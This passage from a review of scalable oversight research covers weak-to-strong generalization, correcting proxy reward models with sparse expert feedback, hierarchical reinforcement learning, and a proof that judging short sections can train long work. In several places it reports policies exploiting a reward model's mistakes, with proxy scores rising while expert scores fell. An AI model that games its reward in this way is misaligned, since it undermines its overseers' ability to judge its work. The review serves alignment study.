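Sun and colleagues also used the reward model to train a policy with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

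| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Step labels from people* | | | |
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| Easy problems, reward for right answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| All problems, with the reward model | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| *Step labels from an automatic method* | | | |
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Easy problems, reward for right answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
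| All problems, with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The researchers stress that 34.0 per cent beats the previous best result of 33.0, which came from training on all five levels. But most of the improvement is on easy problems. The percentages imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the policy in the last row solved 42 hard problems, three more than before reinforcement learning. With human step labels, the number of hard problems solved rose from 32 to 39. Another algorithm matched all three figures in the last row while practising only on easy problems. When it also practised on hard problems, its accuracy on them fell to 10.7 per cent.

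There is therefore much better evidence that such a reward model can choose among finished solutions than that it can train a policy on hard problems. Training is more demanding because a policy trained against a fixed reward model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Sun and colleagues also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 further problems from all five levels. That check requires correct answers to hard problems, so it isn't available to an economist who can't mark the long essays.

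### Weak supervisors and strong models

Instead of marking only easy work, people could mark the hard work badly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, making many mistakes. A much larger model, the student, trains on those labels. For comparison, another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, and its accuracy serves as the ceiling. The result is

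performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent right, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student reaches 75 per cent, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only matches its supervisor has recovered none of it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that other researchers have since adopted the procedure, and Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI agents did research to raise the share of the gap recovered.

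The method assumes that the student already has the ability and only needs to learn what the supervisor wants. In Burns and colleagues' example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has an internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked for. Poor labels might then be enough to identify that representation.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts. According to the paper's introduction, a GPT-4 model with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 sets of language questions, but the median in the detailed results was only about 25 per cent for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On chess puzzles, recovery could exceed 40 per cent when the two models were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest supervisors. When predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people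 preferred, students recovered roughly 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20. This last result is the most worrying, because predicting preferences is what a reward model does in training from human feedback.

Better training methods helped on some tasks, but none worked on all of them. One method rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the labels. It raised the median on the language questions from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. For chess, using a series of intermediate-sized models, each supervising the next, improved the results. On preferences, first training the student on the conversations without labels added 10 to 20 percentage points.

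#### Which mistakes the student copies

A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would copy every mistake and do no better than the supervisor. Doing better depends on the mistakes being harder to learn than the task. Random mistakes follow no rule that a student could learn, but a student can learn a consistent bias, such as a preference for confident prose. The first experiments by Burns and colleagues with artificial mistakes are consistent with this explanation, since students did better when the mistakes were harder to imitate.

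Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But the students had no particular practice at imitating small language models, whereas systems that learn from human writing get a lot of practice at predicting what people will say. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may find human mistakes easy to reproduce, so their own results may be too optimistic. They also note that the students had probably seen people perform many of the test tasks in their training text. Abilities beyond the human level would have no such examples and might be harder to bring out.

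Later work tends to attribute the limit to the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor must do well on new cases and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. It also concludes that the student must not train on the labels for too long. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports greater improvement when supervisor and student both had 7 billion parameters than when the supervisor had only 1.5 billion. If people are the supervisors, the method may therefore work worst on the tasks they are least able to evaluate.

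*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how weak labels can bring out a feature the student already has. In this account, the student surpasses its supervisor because it learns the target task and keeps its knowledge of other tasks, knowledge the supervisor never had. This is a more modest advantage than giving correct answers where the supervisor gives wrong ones.

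### Correcting a proxy with a few expert verdicts

Suppose now that the economist can judge the long essays well, but only a few of them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a way to stretch such verdicts, similar in spirit to the semi-supervised reinforcement learning of 2016. A cheap proxy reward guides most of the training, and an expert corrects the proxy as the policy changes:

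1. The policy trains on scores from the proxy, which is a language model of about the same strength as the policy.
2. At intervals, the expert scores a small sample of the policy's new work. Training stops if the expert's scores have fallen.
3. The expert writes detailed feedback on fresh work from the current policy.
4. The researchers update the proxy with this feedback, and training resumes.

The experiments tested the procedure on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for a first experiment to test an AI safety research proposal. Stronger language models served as the experts instead of humans, with Claude Opus 4.1 used for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans.

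The researchers updated the proxy in two ways. In one, they added the expert's feedback to the proxy's prompt, for example as a marking guide. They checked 100 pieces of work after every 50 training steps and revised the prompt when the expert's scores had clearly dropped. In the other, they fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's written assessments. Fine-tuned proxies were harder to exploit, so here the researchers skipped the check in the second step and updated the proxy at fixed intervals.

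#### Results for the two models

Here the performance gap is the difference between the untrained policy and one trained directly on the expert's scores. Direct training used on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the research plans.

| Proxy | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8% of the gap | 39% of the gap |
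| Feedback in the prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on full written feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The uncorrected proxy improved the stories by only about 3 points and the research plans by about 7. Even these figures overstate its value, because Ye and Benton used the expert to find the point at which training had helped most. After that point, the scores given by the proxy kept rising while those given by the expert fell. Feedback in the prompt helped with the stories but did no better than the uncorrected proxy with the research plans. Most of the benefit came from fine-tuning.

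The written comments mattered more than the scores. A proxy that learned only to predict the expert's scores stopped being useful within 200 training steps of each update, although it had as much data as the most successful version. A proxy that learned only from the comments did as well as one that had both. An economist's comment that an essay confuses rent with profit probably applies to many other essays, while a score of 62 doesn't show what to look for.

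#### Why the verdicts must be recent

A short calculation explains why a poor proxy can help at first. For a small amount of training,

change in the expert's average score ≈ η · E[R · A],

where R is the expert's score for a piece of work, A is the proxy's score compared with its average for the same prompt, η is the size of the training step, and E is the average over the policy's current work. If the proxy tends to favour what the expert favours, the product is positive on average and training helps. But training also changes the work over which the average runs. As the policy improved its proxy scores, its work moved towards cases on which proxy and expert disagreed.

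Ye and Benton found that the formula nearly always predicted progress, even while the expert's scores were falling, possibly because stories can suddenly become incoherent or far too long. A developer therefore can't replace the expert's checks with an early measurement of how well the two judges agree.

In another experiment, they retrained the story-writing policy from scratch with proxies from different stages. Proxies that had learned from feedback on later work recovered the whole gap, but a proxy that had seen only the untrained policy's work did not, even though all of them agreed with the expert about equally well on early work. This is direct evidence that labels go out of date as an agent learns.

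The savings are large, but fine-tuning still needs thousands of expert judgements. For the stories, the fine-tuned version that used the fewest began with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. At one essay each working day, the first batch alone would take the economist about twelve years. Smaller batches may not work, since fine-tuning on too few examples at first made the proxy agree less with the expert. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and repeated runs with the same data varied considerably.

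### Experiments that need an answer key

All of these experiments measured success using known correct answers, which the hardest tasks lack. Hase and colleagues and Sun and colleagues had correct answers to the hard questions, and Burns and colleagues needed correct labels to calculate the ceiling. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort yields reliable labels, such as unsolved scientific problems.

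Ye and Benton defined success by the expert's opinion. Recovering 100 per cent of the gap therefore means that Claude Opus rated the policy's work as highly as it would have after direct training, including on points where Claude Opus is wrong. This fits their aim, which was to reduce the cost of good judgements, not to replace bad ones. But the experiment did not test whether the research plans would have worked. Bowkis and colleagues also class writing as a task on which people can already give a reliable training signal, so success with stories is weak evidence about tasks where they can't.

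Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of developers who want an AI system to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Such designs are hard to judge, so the developers could instead train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those predictions are easy to check. If those tests don't measure honesty, the system will learn to predict a flawed measurement, and its designs may repeat the flaw. To find out whether they do, the developers would have to judge the designs, which is what they were trying to avoid. The alternative is a theory of generalization good enough to predict whether the designs will be flawed without examining them, and no such theory exists yet.

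For now, Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments on problems that are hard to judge but have known answers. Non-specialists could supervise work that specialists then mark, or a model could attempt research problems that people solved only after its training data ended. Both would be harder tests than school questions. But applying a good result to problems that no specialist can judge would still rely on easy-to-hard generalization, and nobody knows how to measure how far the result would have to generalize.

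## The case for dividing a task among sub-agents

A few expert judgements are more useful when each one covers fewer decisions. Hierarchical reinforcement learning aims for this by having an upper level make only the few large choices, such as an essay's thesis and the order of its arguments.

### Paying workers for obedience

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) organized a learning program as a hierarchy of managers and tested it in a maze with a hidden goal. Each manager set tasks for the level below and rewarded or punished the result, and only the lowest level moved through the maze. One manager covered the whole maze, four managers below it covered a quarter each, and each further level split its areas into quarters again, down to single squares. A manager could order the level below to move to the next area north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal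 inside the current area.

Under the rule of reward hiding, a manager rewards a worker for carrying out an order even if the order was a mistake, and gives no reward to a worker that fails to carry it out, even if the outcome suits the manager. If the goal of a maze is in the south-east and the manager orders a worker to go north-west, the worker is still rewarded for getting there. The lower levels can therefore learn to get around the maze before the program first finds the goal. Dayan and Hinton also used information hiding. A worker doesn't know what order its manager received, and a manager learns whether the level below completed an order and how much effort that took, but not how it was done.

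In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal program was slower at first than an ordinary algorithm because it wasted many moves on impossible orders and searches in the wrong places. It later learned much faster because it could send the agent straight to a distant part of the maze. The same thing happened when the researchers moved the goal. They made little effort to tune the programs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

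The scheme also has drawbacks. Each worker has to learn every task that its manager might set, including useless ones, and because it isn't given the larger aim, it sometimes misses a shortcut. More seriously, a manager that sees only which quarter the agent is in may be unable to predict what an order will lead to. Dayan and Hinton warn that this can make a problem insoluble.

### Choosing doors in a maze of rooms

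Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave hierarchies a more general mathematical form. They extended the idea of an action to that of an option, a course of action that may last many steps. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, which lists the states where the option may start
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

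An option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Under its policy, the agent reaches for the knob and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open.

The main example is a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent moves in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and in one of the other directions otherwise. Each room has two options, one for walking to each of its two doorways. The upper level chooses a doorway, and the lower level takes the steps to reach it.

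To pick a door, the upper level needs the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward that it can expect from there on:

V(s) = max over o of E[r + γᵏV(s′)].

Here o is any option that may start in state s, r is the discounted reward collected while it runs, k is the number of steps it takes, and s′ is the state where it stops. Suppose γ is 0.9 and there is no reward along the way. An option that leads to a doorway 5 steps away with a value of 0.5 is worth 0.9⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 0.30, and one that leads to a doorway 10 steps away with a value of 0.9 is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 0.9 ≈ 0.31. The upper level therefore chooses the farther doorway, without having to consider the individual steps.

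Sutton and colleagues set the value of every cell except the goal to zero, then applied the equation repeatedly. Correct values spread outwards by one cell per round when they used single steps, but when they used the doorway options and placed the goal in a doorway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds.

An agent can also learn these values from experience, without knowing in advance where each option leads. When an option ends, the agent corrects its estimate Q(s, o) of what the option is worth:

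Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)],

where α sets the size of the correction and the maximum is over the options o′ that may start in s′. Agents with doorway options found the goal much sooner, even on their first attempt. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, agents that had only doorway options did worse in the long run, because they could reach it only by stumbling on it between doors. An upper level can do no better than its options allow.

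An agent can also stop an option before finishing it. At each step it can compare the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switch if choosing again has the higher value. Sutton and colleagues proved that this improves on always finishing, provided that the values are correct.

The researchers wrote the doorway options by hand, and finding good options automatically is much harder. *Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) notes that much of the later work on discovering options ignored the initiation set because it is hard to learn from data.

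### Rare rewards above, frequent rewards below

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, one mistake is enough to fail, and an untrained agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. The agent completes the task, and earns a reward, in about 0.6 per cent of attempts. Now suppose a manager splits the task into five parts of 20 steps. A worker completes a given part, and earns a synthetic reward, 36 per cent of the time. Once the workers are reliable, the manager has only five decisions to get right. If it gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it succeeds in 77 per cent of attempts, so it has many successes to learn from.

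This is why Amodei and colleagues hoped that rare human rewards at the top would be enough. The arithmetic assumes that the manager already has useful subgoals, although hierarchies also have a formal guarantee under certain conditions. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) reported a similar result with several agents acting at once. Given an adequate set of subgoals to choose from, workers rewarded for reaching their manager's subgoals did substantially better than agents that shared one reward.

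Synthetic rewards are easy to compute in a maze because a program can check whether the agent is standing in a doorway. In the land-tax essay, a manager might order a section showing that a tax on rent doesn't reduce the supply of land. Someone or something then has to judge whether the section shows this, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Reward hiding also means that the synthetic reward measures whether the worker did what the manager ordered, so a worker could earn the full reward for a sound section that serves a bad argument. There is a separate risk that the worker learns to earn the reward without doing the work.

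### The upper level's shifting world

*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) explains that while the lower level is still learning, the same upper-level choice in the same state can lead to markedly different outcomes. For example, an upper level may learn to avoid the north door because the walker never gets there, and keep avoiding it after the walker has improved. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) concludes that, without a correction, the upper level can learn a stable policy only once the lower level has finished learning.

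The problem is worst for algorithms that reuse stored experience, which generally need far less data than those that don't. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes relabeling the old records. Suppose the upper level ordered the walker to the north door, but the walker went to the west door. The method looks for the order that would make the current walker most likely to take those steps. If that order is "west door", the method replaces "north door" with it in the record, and the upper level learns what ordering the walker to the west door leads to. The paper presents this as an approximation.

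Another method relabels the order with the place the walker actually reached. According to *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*, the new labels fit the old walker, not the current one. The work on timed subgoals found that this matters most when the surroundings change by themselves. If the old walker took 40 steps to the west door and the current one takes 10, a gate that opens and closes on a timer may be open in the record but closed when the current walker arrives. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) still describes the mismatch between old experience and the current lower level as the biggest challenge for this kind of training.

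Human judgements of subgoals would go out of date in the same way. A person who watched the early walker might reasonably judge "go to the north door" a bad order, but that judgement would be wrong a day later.

### Language models that write their own subgoals

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) applied the idea to language models that act over many turns. A single model acts at both levels. On each turn it keeps or replaces its current subgoal, writes the subgoal in words, and chooses an action. For the task "clean some cup and put it in cabinet", the subgoals might be to find a cup, clean it and put it away.

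Training has to divide the credit for a success among these three decisions. HiPER does this with two learned estimates of future reward. N(s) is the reward to expect if the model writes a new subgoal in state s, and C(s, g) is the reward to expect if it continues with subgoal g. Leaving out discounting and some weighting of later results, the credits are:

- for an action, the reward from that turn to the end of the subgoal, plus N(end), minus C(s, g)
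- for a subgoal, the reward while it lasted, plus N(end), minus N(start)
- for switching, (1 − β)[N(s) − C(s, g)], and for keeping, −β[N(s) − C(s, g)], where β is the probability that the model would switch

If the expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the model cleans the cup, that subgoal gets 0.3 credit, even if the model later puts the cup in the wrong place. The switching rule is a learned version of the comparison Sutton and colleagues proposed. If a new subgoal is worth 0.7, the old one is worth 0.4 and β is 0.2, switching gets 0.24 credit and keeping the old one gets −0.06. The model learns only from fresh attempts, so it has no old records to relabel.

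Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With a model of 7 billion parameters, HiPER completed 97.4 per cent of the household tasks and 83.3 per cent of the shopping tasks, compared with 90.8 and 75.2 per cent for GiGPO, the best earlier method. It reached 80 per cent on the household tasks after about 50 training steps, while two standard methods needed about 140. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, HiPER completed 91.3 per cent of the household tasks that involve finding and placing two objects, compared with 76.4 per cent for GiGPO and 56.1 per cent for PPO, a standard algorithm without a hierarchy.

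Some of the improvement comes from making the model write down subgoals. With HiPER's prompt, PPO's success on all household tasks rose from 68.2 to 81.3 per cent with the smaller model. HiPER reached 95.3 per cent, and its way of dividing credit probably accounts for most of the remaining difference. But the prompt did not help every method, and before any training it lowered the model's success from 8.3 to 2.9 per cent.

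### Subgoals that last a single turn

Peng and colleagues report that their model switched subgoals often at first and then learned to keep one for several turns. In October 2026, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, by Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, reported a different result from running the published HiPER code with smaller models. An agent using a 0.6-billion-parameter model replaced a subgoal that was only one turn old on 55 per cent of turns in ALFWorld and 60 per cent in WebShop. The average subgoal in ALFWorld lasted 1.7 turns. The two results are compatible, because a larger model may be better at sticking to a plan.

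Their remedy subtracts 0.1 from the credit for switching subgoals when the current one is one turn old, and from the credit for keeping a subgoal that is at least eight turns old. It leaves the task reward and the credit for subgoals and actions unchanged. With this change, subgoals in ALFWorld lasted 4.0 turns on average, and the rate of premature switching fell to 7 per cent. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed at each method's best point in training.

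| Model and benchmark | GiGPO (no hierarchy) | HiPER | HiPER with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 59.1 | 83.3 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop | 51.3 | 61.4 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ALFWorld | 12.5 | 28.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 1.6 | 1.8 | 17.6 |

Each figure averages only three runs. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues chose the penalty size based on its success with the Qwen model on ALFWorld, so the result for that pairing may be inflated. They also turned off HiPER's own penalties for keeping a subgoal and did not test whether tuning them would have worked just as well.

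HiPER did much better than GiGPO in ALFWorld even when its subgoals rarely lasted two turns. Much of its advantage there may therefore have little to do with long-term plans. In one run, only 1.6 per cent of the model's output was in the required format by the end of training, so software could no longer read most of its decisions to keep or switch subgoals. The model still completed 81.2 per cent of the tasks.

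### Human instructions for both levels

In HiPER, people specify only the task. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, let people say in ordinary language which subtasks an agent should choose and how it should carry them out. A language model turns each instruction into a program that calculates an extra reward. The rewards for the two levels are then

upper level: task reward during the option + h(o⁻, s, o)

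lower level: reward for progress on the subtask + l(s, o, a),

where h depends on the previous option o⁻, the state s and the new option o, and l depends on the state, the current option and the action a.

An ordinary reward depends only on the state and the action, which limits what people can ask for. In a simulated kitchen, an agent had to carry apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between the two and keeping away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. An ordinary reward can't favour alternation if the state doesn't record which item the agent delivered last. The language model that wrote the rewards also struggled to express the rule about the stool. Its ordinary rewards penalized being near the stool only when the agent picked up or put down an egg, so the agent didn't avoid the stool on the way.

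Qian and colleagues generated 24 candidate rewards of each kind for three simulated tasks. They then measured what share of the agents that completed each task also followed the instructions perfectly. In a rescue task, the share was 69 per cent with rewards at both levels and 12.5 per cent with ordinary rewards. The corresponding figures were 62.5 per cent and zero in the apples-and-eggs task, and 93 and 10 per cent in a salad-making task with a preferred order of chopping. Thirty people without special expertise then watched videos from two of the tasks and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents had followed the instructions. The average rating for the rescue task was 4.64 with rewards at both levels and 3.46 with ordinary rewards. For the salad-making task, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70.

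This is good evidence that people can control a hierarchical agent more precisely when they can address each level separately. But the researchers supplied the list of options themselves, and anyone can see from a video whether an agent chopped the tomatoes first. The same method would let an economist specify the order of arguments in an essay on land taxes, but it wouldn't help the economist judge whether the arguments were right.

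### Subgoals that people can read

Most of this research aims to help agents learn from sparse rewards, and for that purpose any subgoal that speeds up learning is good. Such a subgoal can still be unsuitable for oversight, which requires subgoals that a person can understand and judge, and a reason to believe that the agent is really pursuing them.

In many neural-network hierarchies, an order is a list of numbers. A person can mark the numbers on a map if they are coordinates in a maze, but can't interpret them if they come from a representation that the network learned, even though the worker at the lower level may respond to them reliably. An order's meaning for the worker is just its effect on the worker's choices. Dayan and Hinton already noted that workers don't need to understand their orders at first.

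Written subgoals look much better, since anyone can read "clean the cup". They could also save people time, because a 50-turn attempt has only about 29 subgoals to check at 1.7 turns per subgoal, and about 12 at 4.0. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues suggest that subgoals that persist across actions can make agents easier to interpret.

However, unlike a worker in feudal reinforcement learning, the model in HiPER gets credit only for its expected success at the whole task, not for following its subgoals. If writing "clean the cup" before opening a cabinet happened to raise that expected success, training would reinforce the combination. The run with mostly unreadable output is an extreme case, and a person who watched only the success rate would not have noticed the problem.

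Some designs tie the words more closely to the actions. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues describe HIPIF, which adds rewards for progress on subgoals, and Multi², which trains its upper level on a dataset of example subgoals. Neither feature guarantees that the subgoals are sensible. Peng and colleagues offer sample transcripts and statistics on switching as evidence that their model's subgoals are meaningful. A more direct test would be to show people a subgoal, ask them to predict what the agent will do next, and compare their predictions with its actions.

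## A proof that feedback on short pieces can suffice

Readable subgoals are most useful for oversight if people can also judge the agent's work on each one. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, feedback on pieces short enough to assess can train the whole agent to produce work that is too long for any judge to assess.

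### A judge with a short reading span

In the model, an upper-level policy makes Hh choices and a sub-policy takes Hl steps to carry out each one, so a finished piece of work takes Hh × Hl steps. Every step earns a reward between 0 and 1. A human judge can accurately evaluate only pieces of up to max(Hh, Hl) steps.

Yan and Lipton's example is an argumentative essay. A short essay on land taxes might have five arguments of 200 words each. If every word counts as a step, then Hh is 5, Hl is 200, and the essay can score at most 1,000 points. The judge can assess up to 200 steps, which is enough for one argument or an outline with five entries, but not for the whole essay.

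The model also includes a goal function g(s, a), which gives the state where a section should end. For an essay, s is the text so far, a is an instruction such as "add an argument from the fixed supply of land", and g(s, a) is the essay with that argument added. People have to supply this function, which Yan and Lipton consider reasonable because writers already know how to outline an essay and expand each point.

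With two levels, a judge who is reliable on L steps can in principle supervise work of L² steps, so one who is reliable on 200 words could supervise a text of 40,000 words. A third level would extend this much further, but the proofs cover only two. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) leaves open the question of how to go beyond two levels in a simple and scalable way.

The limit applies only to how much the judge reads at a time. In the version that uses scores, the judge scores every section of every practice essay, and so reads all 1,000 words of each. Amodei and colleagues had almost the reverse in mind, with people giving rare rewards at the top level and automatic rewards below. Yan and Lipton's method therefore helps when work is too long to judge at once, but it does little to reduce the total amount of judging.

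### A bonus for reaching the subgoal

Suppose first that the judge gives numerical scores. A sub-policy that earned only the score for its own section might write 200 elegant words and leave the argument unfinished, so that the next section has nothing to build on. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus:

reward for a section = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_Hl + κ if the section ends at g(s, a).

The bonus κ must be at least 2HhHl, which is 2,000 points for the essay, and large enough that the best sub-policy always reaches its subgoal.

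Suppose there are two sub-policies for writing the first argument. The first always completes the argument and scores 150 for its prose. The second scores 190 but leaves the argument incomplete 10 per cent of the time. The remaining four sections are worth up to 800 points, so incomplete arguments could lower the essay's score by 80 points on average, twice what the better prose adds. If the bonus for completing the argument is 100, the second sub-policy scores higher on average, 280 against 250. If the bonus is 2,000, the first scores higher, 2,150 against 1,990.

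The bonus includes a factor of 2 because missing a subgoal can have two effects. It can lower the score of the remaining sections by up to HhHl points. The learning algorithm also plans as though every section will end at its subgoal, so it may overestimate the score for the rest of the essay by up to another HhHl points. With a bonus of 2HhHl, a sub-policy that misses its subgoal loses at least as many points as the whole essay could lose from the miss. A smaller bonus might work in practice, but the proof would not cover it.

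### Losses that add up

Regret is the return that an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy available. Here the best policy is the best one that always reaches its subgoals. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Yan and Lipton's main theorem for scores is

total regret ≤ sum over subtasks of [B(n) + HhHl√n],

where n is the number of times the agent attempts a subtask and B(n) is an upper limit on the regret of the algorithm that learns it. With a standard learning algorithm, total regret over K essays grows in proportion to √K. The average loss per essay then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so it takes four times as many essays to halve it.

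The sum matters because it makes the losses from different sections add rather than multiply. If every section falls 5 per cent short of the best possible score, the essay also falls 5 per cent short, whether it has five sections or a hundred. If each section instead multiplied the essay's value by 0.95, five sections would leave 77 per cent of the value and a hundred would leave 0.6 per cent.

#### How the proof works

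When the algorithm has little evidence about a subtask, it optimistically estimates the return as the highest that the evidence allows, which makes the upper level more likely to try that subtask. Yan and Lipton show, by working backwards from the last section, that with high probability the algorithm's forecast for the essay is never below the score of the best policy. Regret is therefore at most the forecast minus the actual score.

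The proof then divides this gap among the sections. The gap consists of the shortfall in each section's own score, the damage from missed subgoals, and random variation that mostly cancels out. The damage is at most 2HhHl times the probability of a miss. Since the bonus is at least 2HhHl, the shortfall and the damage together are no larger than what the sub-policy loses under its own reward. A sub-policy that learns to earn more of its own reward therefore also reduces the loss for the whole essay.

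While the lower level is still learning, the results of the upper level's choices keep shifting. The same device deals with this problem. The algorithm assumes that each section ends at its subgoal, rather than estimating where it will end, and the bonus makes this assumption increasingly accurate.

#### What the judge has to provide

The upper level needs no separate feedback because it can add up the sections' scores. This works only if all the scores are on one scale, so that a judge who gives 150 points to an argument about rents and 120 to one about fairness is also judging the first argument to be worth more.

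The standard algorithm also needs a score for each step, which would mean scoring every word. Yan and Lipton allow other algorithms, and one score per section may be enough. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, proved that when the judge reports the sum of the rewards over each stretch of steps, dividing a trajectory into more stretches hardly speeds up learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the average loss can shrink towards zero with a single graded score for each whole attempt. If a judge could score whole essays accurately, dividing them would bring little benefit in this setting, so the case for dividing them depends on the judge being able to score only short pieces accurately.

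#### Many different subtasks

The guarantee weakens as the number of different subtasks grows. Suppose each essay uses five of 20 possible arguments. If writing an argument is the same task whatever comes before it, there are 20 subtasks. If the task depends on which arguments the essay already contains, there are 100,720. The number of essays needed for the theorem to guarantee a given average loss is proportional to the number of subtasks, so it is about 5,000 times larger in the second case.

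Hierarchical learning has the clearest advantage when subtasks are small and many of them are the same, as in a maze with many identical rooms. The sections of a good essay are less alike, since each has to take account of the others.

### Comparisons cannot rank the subgoals

Human feedback usually consists of comparisons rather than scores, and this changes the result. The formula that links comparisons to scores uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 50 points to every draft of the argument about rents would therefore not change the comparisons among those drafts. So if readers only compare drafts of the same argument, their comparisons can't show whether the argument about rents is worth more than the one about fairness.

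To prove this, Yan and Lipton construct two tasks that produce identical comparisons within each subgoal, but a different subgoal is better in each. A deterministic algorithm that sees the same comparisons makes the same choice in both tasks, so it chooses wrongly in one. Its loss there stays the same no matter how many comparisons it receives.

Readers may then have to compare outlines as well as sections. This is a theoretical reason to let people give input to both levels of an agent, as Qian and colleagues did in their experiments with instructions.

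Section comparisons are sometimes enough, however. For this kind of feedback, Yan and Lipton assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with the same weights in every section. If readers care only about accuracy and clarity, and drafts of each argument vary in both, comparing drafts reveals the weights, and we can then use the weights to rank the arguments. This fails if the arguments also differ in something that is the same across all drafts of an argument, such as its relevance to the thesis.

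### Perfect sections or current ones

The value of an outline depends on how well the system writes its sections, so Yan and Lipton consider two instructions for a judge who compares outlines. The judge could assume that the system will write every section as well as possible, or take into account how well it writes them now.

Suppose two outlines differ in one entry. The first has an argument from statistics, which the system currently writes well enough to score 90 points but could write well enough to score 180. The second has an argument from history, which the system currently writes at 150 points and could write at 155. A judge who assumes the system will write each argument as well as it can prefers the first outline by 25 points, while a judge who goes by how the system writes now prefers the second by 60.

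Imagining perfect sections is less work for the judge, who doesn't have to know what the system can do. But the judge's answers are biased as long as the actual sections are imperfect. This bias shrinks as the sub-policies improve, so reducing it takes more section comparisons, not more outline comparisons.

Judgements of current execution don't have this bias, but they require the judge to know how good the sections are. In Yan and Lipton's algorithm, the outline comparisons come after all the section comparisons, so the sub-policies have stopped changing by then. But the judge would still have to read 1,000 words to see one sample of each section in an outline, and can't do that reliably. Yan and Lipton suggest that AI assistance might supply the information, but they leave the method to future research.

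With Nl comparisons of sections and Nh comparisons of outlines, the guaranteed error shrinks as follows.

| Feedback | Size of the error | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Sections and outlines, imagining perfect execution | Nl^(−1/4) + Nh^(−1/2) | 16 times the section comparisons and 4 times the outline comparisons |
| Sections and outlines, considering current execution | Nl^(−1/2) + Nh^(−1/2) | 4 times as many of both |
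| Sections only, where these are enough | Nl^(−1/2) | 4 times the section comparisons |

The difference becomes large when high accuracy is needed. Reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many section comparisons if the judge considers current execution, and 10,000 times as many if the judge imagines perfect execution. These figures come from upper limits on the error, so the biased answers may do less harm in practice. Where section comparisons are enough, Yan and Lipton recommend not asking about outlines.

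The rates also omit constants, which may be very large. Readers must follow an instruction to treat a missed subgoal as extremely serious, again by at least 2HhHl points, and the required weight doubles each time the target error halves. But comparisons are most informative when the options are close. At a difference of x points, the slope of the curve that turns scores into choices is

1 / (2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

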